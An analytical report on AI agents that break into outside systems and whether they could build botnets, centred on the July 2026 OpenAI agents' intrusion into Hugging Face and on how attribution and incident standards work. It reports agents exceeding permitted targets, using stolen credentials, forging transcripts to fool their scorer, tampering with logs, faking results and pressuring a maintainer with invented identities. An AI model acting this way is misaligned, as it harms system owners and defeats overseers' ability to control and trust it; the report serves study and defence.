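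The evidence is strong by the standards of such cases, though not perfect. METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts and the main record of the board, and estimates it saw a bit over 90% of the relevant activity there. But to deceive the scorer, the agents had found ways to make a transcript show one command while the system ran another. Around 7% of the transcripts contain such substitutions. Those METR found were small, obvious tests, and it notes that a better forgery would be harder to detect. Hugging Face's separate records make it very unlikely that the account of the main events is wrong.

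For less than two days, AI agents controlled something that worked like a small botnet inside one company, and no person had told them to build it. If a botnet requires lasting control, or machines that belong to many people, this was an ordinary network intrusion except that the intruders were AI agents. That seems the better description, because attackers often set up a command channel during a break-in, and investigators don't usually call every such break-in a botnet.

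### Other incidents of the year

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests, and that a malicious software package from one of them had run on 15 systems. The package's spread is the closest example here of how a botnet grows, because the same software reached several machines without anyone attacking each one by hand. But a package can run on a system without controlling it, and 15 is well short of every threshold forecasters have proposed except Manifold's chain of three.

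The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of its cyber tests, or about 16% of runs if no run contained more than one. The total number of runs is useful because most reports of misbehaviour don't include how often nothing happened. But the 19 actions weren't necessarily break-ins, since an agent can overstep without capturing a machine. METR mentions that agents from companies other than OpenAI have also set up improvised message boards.

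Adding these cases to the Hugging Face total would be wrong, because machines reached in unconnected tests do not form one botnet, just as the rival Mirai networks did not. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI said the incidents involving the institute and the security company Irregular were separate from the July attack.

Google's Gemini got into three companies, and another incident involved the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. These incidents matter to the people whose systems or records were involved, but the number of organisations an AI enters is a poor guide to whether it has built a botnet. A portal can give access to many people's records but still count as only one target for a botnet.

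In October, after being told never to stop, agents at Trajectory Labs probed the website of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. The instruction is a real example of a pressured goal, but probing a site is only the first stage of breaking into it and doesn't amount to taking over a computer.

The incidents are part of a larger pattern. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results. Faking a result doesn't involve breaking into anything, so 44 is not a count of intrusions, let alone botnets.

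None of these incidents is known to have produced a lasting network of captured machines. The Hugging Face attack came closest, with a working command channel and up to 41 workers, but it lasted only a weekend and the following Monday. This doesn't refute Amodei's warning, but his forecast depends on agents keeping control of machines, and the agents in these cases had not shown they could do that for long against an owner trying to remove them.

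### What the cases had in common

The Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's three breaches and the institute's unsanctioned actions all happened during hacking tests. In such a test, the agent has been told to break into something, its safeguards may be off, and the only open question is which targets are permitted. Agents that went beyond those targets have shown a serious disregard for limits, but their behavior doesn't show that an agent with an ordinary task, such as collecting hotel prices for a travel firm, would start hacking to complete it.

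Irregular's experiment is better evidence on that point. It shows that agents can hack without being told to, because agents given office tasks in a simulated company attacked the company's systems. Those systems belonged to the experiment, so no outsider lost control of a computer, and a simulated company may prompt attacks that a real one wouldn't.

OpenAI's training records contain real examples of the same thing. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet but couldn't open the Google Drive links it needed. It tried to compromise the internal software store to get internet access, and failed. On 13 May, an agent that did have internet access used a stranger's exposed credential to search Hugging Face for the missing protein file. So two months before the attack, an agent whose task had nothing to do with security had already used someone else's access to the same company. The agent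 didn't take over any machine, but this is the real case closest to the travel firm's.

In a third example, an agent had to publish a post on a test website with an "updated" time of a particular minute, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, gained full control of the machine and changed the time directly. The training system rewarded it for this. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one training run that helped produce the model behind most of the July attack.

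These tasks all had a definite goal and no permitted way to reach it. In the July test, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from the 22% of tasks that no model had ever solved. Agents with easy tasks had little reason to look for help. The obstacle need not be deliberate. OpenAI says that unreliable systems and small configuration errors make it hard to ensure that every training task can be solved as intended, and the same is surely true of the jobs that customers give to agents.

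Persistence made matters worse. OpenAI had trained the research model not to give up, and the company found that the longer an agent could work on a problem, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and end up on the board. At Trajectory Labs, the order never to stop called for the same persistence that OpenAI had instilled through training. This slightly complicates the idea of instruction. A company that trains an agent to keep going no matter what has not told it to break in, but the training brings "collect the prices cheaply" closer in meaning to "whatever it takes".

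The agents also had more access than their tasks required. Many of OpenAI's test environments used the same credential for the software store, and the store could reach the internet although the agents couldn't. Once the agents could leave messages there, hundreds of them soon had access to what any one found. A lone agent would have had to find the credentials, get into Hugging Face and build the control channel before its budget ran out. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached by itself.

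OpenAI argues that ordinary customers are much better protected. It found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside an ExploitGym task could drop more than a hundredfold when it gave them the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. It also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the July runs it examined. These results are preliminary, they come from the company whose models did the damage, and METR didn't check them. They are plausible, because an explicit reminder to stay within bounds should help a model that can already recognise when it is out of bounds. But there could still be about as many attacks if customers run a hundred times as many agents, and someone who runs a model on their own computer can leave the reminder out.

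## Attributing a botnet to an AI, and who decides

When Hugging Face shut out its intruders on 13 July 2026, it had thousands of records of their actions and good reason to think they were AI agents, but it didn't know whose agents they were or what anyone had told them to do. Anyone investigating a suspected AI botnet has to find out three things: which machine gives the bots their orders, whether a person or an AI chooses those orders, and whether anyone told the AI to build the botnet. Evidence that answers one of these questions often doesn't help answer the others.

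### Which machine gives the orders

Police and security companies have plenty of practice tracing a botnet to its operator. They follow the bots' traffic to a control server, seize or copy it with the hosting company's help, and find out who paid for it and who logged in. The travel firm's 4,000 routers all connect to one server, so investigators would probably trace the payment for it to the firm fairly quickly.

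Relays and stolen accounts make the search harder, and AI agents can use them as well as people can. In July, the agents passed commands to the captured workers through a page on Hugging Face's own site. An investigator who found that page would still not have known where the agents were running.

Knowing who pays for a server doesn't show who chose the orders it sent. The travel firm's owner might have typed every command himself, or he might have been away when they were sent.

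### Whether a person or an AI chooses them

Speed is useful evidence that an AI was responsible, but it is easy to overrate. The 31-second repair in the JadePuffer attack was too fast for someone typing, but a prewritten script could be even faster. Speed is therefore the strongest evidence when the response fits a problem that nobody could have foreseen, such as an unusual error message on one particular machine.

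The style of the code is weaker evidence, because a person can ask a chatbot for a program and then run it themselves. Darktrace's researchers relied on style with the mining script they caught.

Defenders can also plant text on a decoy machine that only a language model is likely to follow, such as a harmless, pointless request to reply with a certain word. An ordinary script can't interpret the request and a person has no reason to comply, but a language model may treat it as part of its instructions. In 2025 the press reported on a honeypot for AI agents that Palisade Research had built this way. Palisade also timed the replies, since a model can answer faster than a person.

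A visitor that obeys the planted text is very probably using a language model, but one that ignores it may be using one too, because developers train their models to resist hidden instructions. Obedience also doesn't show that the model was acting alone, since a person could have been approving each of its steps.

Session transcripts are much better evidence because they show who proposed each step. TrendAI could separate bandcampro's orders from his AI's suggestions only because it had his logs. If the agent runs on a commercial model, the provider may have similar records because every request passes through its servers.

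Someone still has to look at those records. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs after the Hugging Face disclosure and found six in which its models had reached the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April, about three months before the review. A provider looking for a botnet among its customers would have far more sessions to search, and customers may reasonably object to having their conversations read.

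### Whether anyone told the AI to

Suppose two travel firms use the same agent, and at each firm it infects 4,000 routers with the same program from the same kind of server. Only one firm's owner told the agent, in a message on the second day, that it could go through other people's routers. The network traffic, infected routers and control servers could look exactly alike in both cases, so an investigator who doesn't have the owners' conversations with the agent can't tell the cases apart.

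Anthropic's breaches show how much the wording of a prompt can matter. According to its prompts, Claude, Anthropic's model, was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet connected. In the run that produced the malicious software package, the model reasoned that publishing it on the real internet would be an attack and "not okay". It then published the package after concluding that its surroundings were staged. Someone who saw only the package would have suspected a criminal. The prompt makes the episode look more like confusion, but doesn't fully excuse it, because the model had noticed the problem.

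Showing that nobody gave an instruction is also much harder than showing that somebody did, which takes only one message. To rule out an instruction, an investigator needs the opening prompt, every later message, any memory file that loads at the start of a session, and any orders that reached the agent through another agent or a messaging app.

The people who hold this evidence may also have a stake in the outcome. A criminal could say that his agent built the botnet without being told to, and a company might find it less embarrassing if a model misbehaved than if an employee ordered an attack. Outside investigators help, but their access may be limited. Three investigators examined the July agents' behaviour for METR over a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. OpenAI could redact their report, although METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except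 where noted. The investigators also found that agents had tried to tamper with logs, so it is safer to check transcripts against records that the agents couldn't reach.

An open model running on captured machines might leave no usable record of its instructions. No AI company would receive the requests. The model's weights would be identical to everyone else's copy and contain no trace of its prompts. Any logs would be on computers that the AI controlled and that their owners might restart or wipe.

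A self-copying agent has to carry some instructions, so a captured copy may contain a prompt. But that prompt shows only the copy's current instructions. If earlier copies edited their files as they spread, the original prompt may survive only on the computer of whoever started the first one. Investigators could then be certain that an AI was running a botnet but never learn whether a person had asked for it.

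### Tracing the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face recognised that an AI had carried out the attack before it knew which model was involved or who owned it. Its disclosure of 16 July described an autonomous agent framework that had carried out many thousands of actions across a swarm of short-lived sandboxes and seemed to be built on software for security research. Hugging Face suggested that the model was either a commercial one whose safeguards someone had defeated or an open one without any. These were natural guesses for a company that assumed it had an ordinary attacker, but both were wrong, because most of the agents ran on an unreleased model inside OpenAI.

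Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own computers. The same model later directed the spread in Anthropic's replication experiment. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported that Hugging Face still had not publicly attributed the attack.

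By then OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, asking on 17 July whether the break-in had affected its own data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference, gives the date as 16 July.) On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to strange activity on its internal systems, which staff linked to agents in a hacking test. Nothing yet connected the alert with Hugging Face.

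On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials in files from an outside storage account that the agents had been using. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's internal software store. These three matches are hard to explain unless both companies were investigating the same intruders. OpenAI announced its part in the attack the next day.

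The companies found the link partly by luck. Agents attacking OpenAI's own systems set off the alert of 19 July, and OpenAI says that activity did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in. If those agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, the companies would probably have taken longer to find the link. The network name alone might not have been enough, because it could also have meant that OpenAI was another victim.

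Hugging Face built its timeline, which Schneier quotes, from about 17,600 actions it recovered from logs on a code sandbox the agents had used. The instructions and the agents' reasoning were in OpenAI's records. OpenAI came forward and let outsiders read many of those records, which a criminal would not have done.

### The outages of November 2026

In the case of the November outages, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin repeated an unnamed expert's theory about superintelligence on television before anyone had found an attack. *Megyn Kelly rips Markwayne Mullin over tech outage remark* (Backus, 2026) reports that the government's cybersecurity agency had already told him that it saw no evidence of an attack and that the failures appeared to be unrelated.

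In the longer quotation in The New Republic's *Markwayne Mullin's Strategy for FAA Mess Is to Push Wild Theories*, the expert's theory is that AI programs that repair their own code set off changes elsewhere and overload older systems. Nobody would have broken into anything, so this would be bad maintenance rather than a botnet.

The next day, a classified internal network at the National Security Agency went down. The agency blamed scheduled maintenance. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence" that hackers or another country had caused any of the failures (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). Senator Josh Hawley said that if so many failures at once were a coincidence, it was the greatest in history (Khaleej Times, 2026, *Tech outage wave reaches US government; Trump says all is 'fine'*).

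AI may have played some part in the outages. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox Business that the agency's network had failed after staff installed fixes for a software flaw that somebody had found using AI. If so, AI contributed by helping to find a flaw that needed urgent repair. The aviation agency's explanation also somewhat resembles the expert's theory. In International Business Times' *From FAA Flight Halts to NSA Net* (2026), the agency says that too much data traffic overwhelmed old equipment. The aviation agency had introduced an AI system nationwide three days earlier, but senior officials denied any connection.

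Early denials can be wrong, as when OpenAI saw no link with Hugging Face on the day of its first alert. But that July case left stolen credentials, commands and logs to compare. For the November outages, nobody has produced a control server or a captured program, or even identified an intruder. Several failures in one week are weak evidence of a common attacker, especially since many organisations may have been rushing to install fixes at the same time.

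### An AI's botnet or a person's automated one

The most serious objection to attributing any botnet to an AI comes from the creator of the malware-chain market on Manifold, who doubted that anyone could tell an AI's botnet from a person's automated one. The objection is strong because criminals are common, and an AI working for one could do almost anything with a botnet that an uninstructed AI might do.

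When few botnets are built without instruction, a new botnet can be unlikely to be one of them even if the evidence points that way. Suppose, as an invented example, that investigators know of 10,000 botnets run by AI agents, and that somebody ordered 9,900 of them and nobody ordered the other 100. Suppose also that 60% of the uninstructed botnets earn no money for anyone, compared with 20% of the ordered ones. Then 60 uninstructed botnets and 1,980 ordered ones earn nothing. If a newly discovered botnet also earns nothing, the chance that nobody ordered it is 60 / (60 + 1,980), or about 3%.

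The clue tripled the chance of an uninstructed botnet, but that chance was very low to begin with. It would take five independent clues of the same strength to make it the more likely explanation. Most of the obvious clues don't help at all. Fast responses, AI-written code and obedience to planted text all show that an AI is at work, but that is true of every botnet in the example, including those where a criminal instructed the AI.

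The table gives the result for other invented starting points and for stronger evidence.

| Share of AI-run botnets that nobody ordered | Evidence 3 times likelier if nobody ordered it | 100 times likelier | 1,000 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 in 1,000** | 0.3% | 9% | 50% |
| **1 in 100** | 3% | 50% | 91% |
| **1 in 10** | 25% | 92% | 99% |

Only something like a full set of transcripts containing no order could plausibly be 1,000 times more likely if nobody ordered the botnet than if somebody did. If somebody did order it, the seemingly complete record would have to be forged, or the order would have to have gone through an unrecorded channel. Even with such transcripts, an investigator who initially saw a 1 in 100 chance that nobody ordered the botnet should still see a 9% chance that somebody did.

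Knowing who ran the agents also changes which explanation investigators start from. Once they had traced the July agents to a test at OpenAI, a criminal's order was no longer the obvious explanation, because AI companies very rarely order attacks on companies that host their models. So the market author seems right about botnets that researchers can see only from outside, but too pessimistic about one from an AI company's own tests. Unfortunately, an AI running on captured machines would be the hardest kind to stop, and researchers could usually see its botnet only from outside.

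### Who decides, and by what standard

No institution is responsible for ruling on whether an AI built a botnet without human instruction. Forecasting sites, an international monitor, regulators and a think tank each decide a similar question, but they require different proof.

Forecasting sites come closest to addressing whether an AI acted without human instruction. In April 2025, Manifold traders gave an 88% chance that Metaculus question 16014, about independent unauthorised access, would resolve yes. In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave only a one in four chance that an AI would gain access to systems outside its designated environment before April 2027.

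The July 2026 break-in seems to meet the wording of both Metaculus question titles. It is unclear whether Metaculus has resolved either question since then, or on what reasoning. The best argument for a no on question 16014 would be that OpenAI gave the agents human guidance by telling them to hack. That argument seems weak, because the instructions covered only the test's own targets.

Settling such a question can take a long time. Metaculus' *When will an agentized LLM system like Auto GPT be first reported* (2023), about the first significant harm from an early kind of AI agent, closed to forecasts in June 2023 and was still unresolved two years later. That may only be because nothing had clearly qualified, but a verdict on a botnet is likely to be similarly slow.

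The standard of proof also varies. The self-replication question relies on "credible sources", which in practice will often mean the press. Press reports are reasonably good evidence of whether a break-in happened, but much less reliable on what an agent had been told, because reporters rarely see the prompts. Manifold's market based on the MIT AI Risk Initiative is stricter. Under its rules, news coverage counts if a major outlet is clearly reporting the findings of official bodies. Even a detailed account of a botnet from OpenAI might not meet that standard.

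A strict standard changes what a forecast means. A Metaculus question asked whether it would be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July incident took any of OpenAI's model weights. It had 14 forecasters and stood at 7%. That is the forecast chance that someone confirms a theft by the deadline, and the chance that a theft occurred could be higher. The same difference would apply to a botnet question that asks for confirmation.

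The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, sorts events by harm. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or damage to property. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. A botnet that damaged property would count as an incident whether or not a criminal had ordered it.

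The OECD's incident monitor gives causes, but not reliably. *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure*, written before anyone knew whose agents they were, gives the cause as "malfunction or misuse". *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), written after OpenAI's announcement, gives malfunction alone. A week later, *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) gives both malfunction and misuse. The difference matters because misuse normally implies that a person wanted the attack.

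AI generates these explanations from news articles, and the monitor carries a warning not to treat them as the OECD's official views. The warning is needed, because some entries are unreliable. The OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) dates the attack to 22 July, more than a week after it ended. The OECD's *OpenAI Bots Escape and Attempt Cyber Attack, Prompting Safety Warnings* refers to 700 bots that conspired in a cyberattack, yet classifies the story as a hazard because "no harm has occurred yet". The source article was mainly about future risks, which may explain the label. At least five entries cover the same attack, so counting entries would overstate the number of attacks.

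Legal duties to report are more formal but have a high threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering them. These include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. One such risk is a cyberattack that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight". Because this wording concerns supervision, an attack that a criminal ordered and then left to run could qualify.

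The travel firm's 4,000 routers would fall far short of those thresholds. A developer might still have to report the case under another clause, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue about whether the July agents' attempts to fool their scorer fall under this clause.

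The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. It defines these incidents by their results, including deaths, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property. A large botnet could well qualify, whether or not anyone ordered its creation. Both laws place the reporting duty on developers, who may never learn what others do with a model they have released for download.

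The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades warning signs instead of individual events. It lists seven indicators, such as deception and acquiring resources without authorisation, and levels from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (control measures have failed and corrections don't work). Level 2 covers isolated incidents outside the laboratory. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm.

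In August 2026 the institute rated the incidents at Hugging Face, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute Level 2. In the UK case, an agent invented online identities to press a software project's maintainer into accepting malicious code. The institute's own analysis finds three indicators together in this behavior, which is one of the marks of Level 4. Level 2 is still defensible if a case has to meet every condition of the higher level, since the incidents were not widespread and the UK institute reported no evidence of harm. But the scale doesn't make clear whether every condition is necessary, so two careful people could give the same botnet different levels.

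The think tank also asked what the test prompts had said, though none of its levels requires anyone to find out. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations. That would make such questions easier to answer for agents that AI companies run themselves. It would do little for a model downloaded to someone's laptop, because the only person who knows its instructions may also have the most to lose by revealing them.
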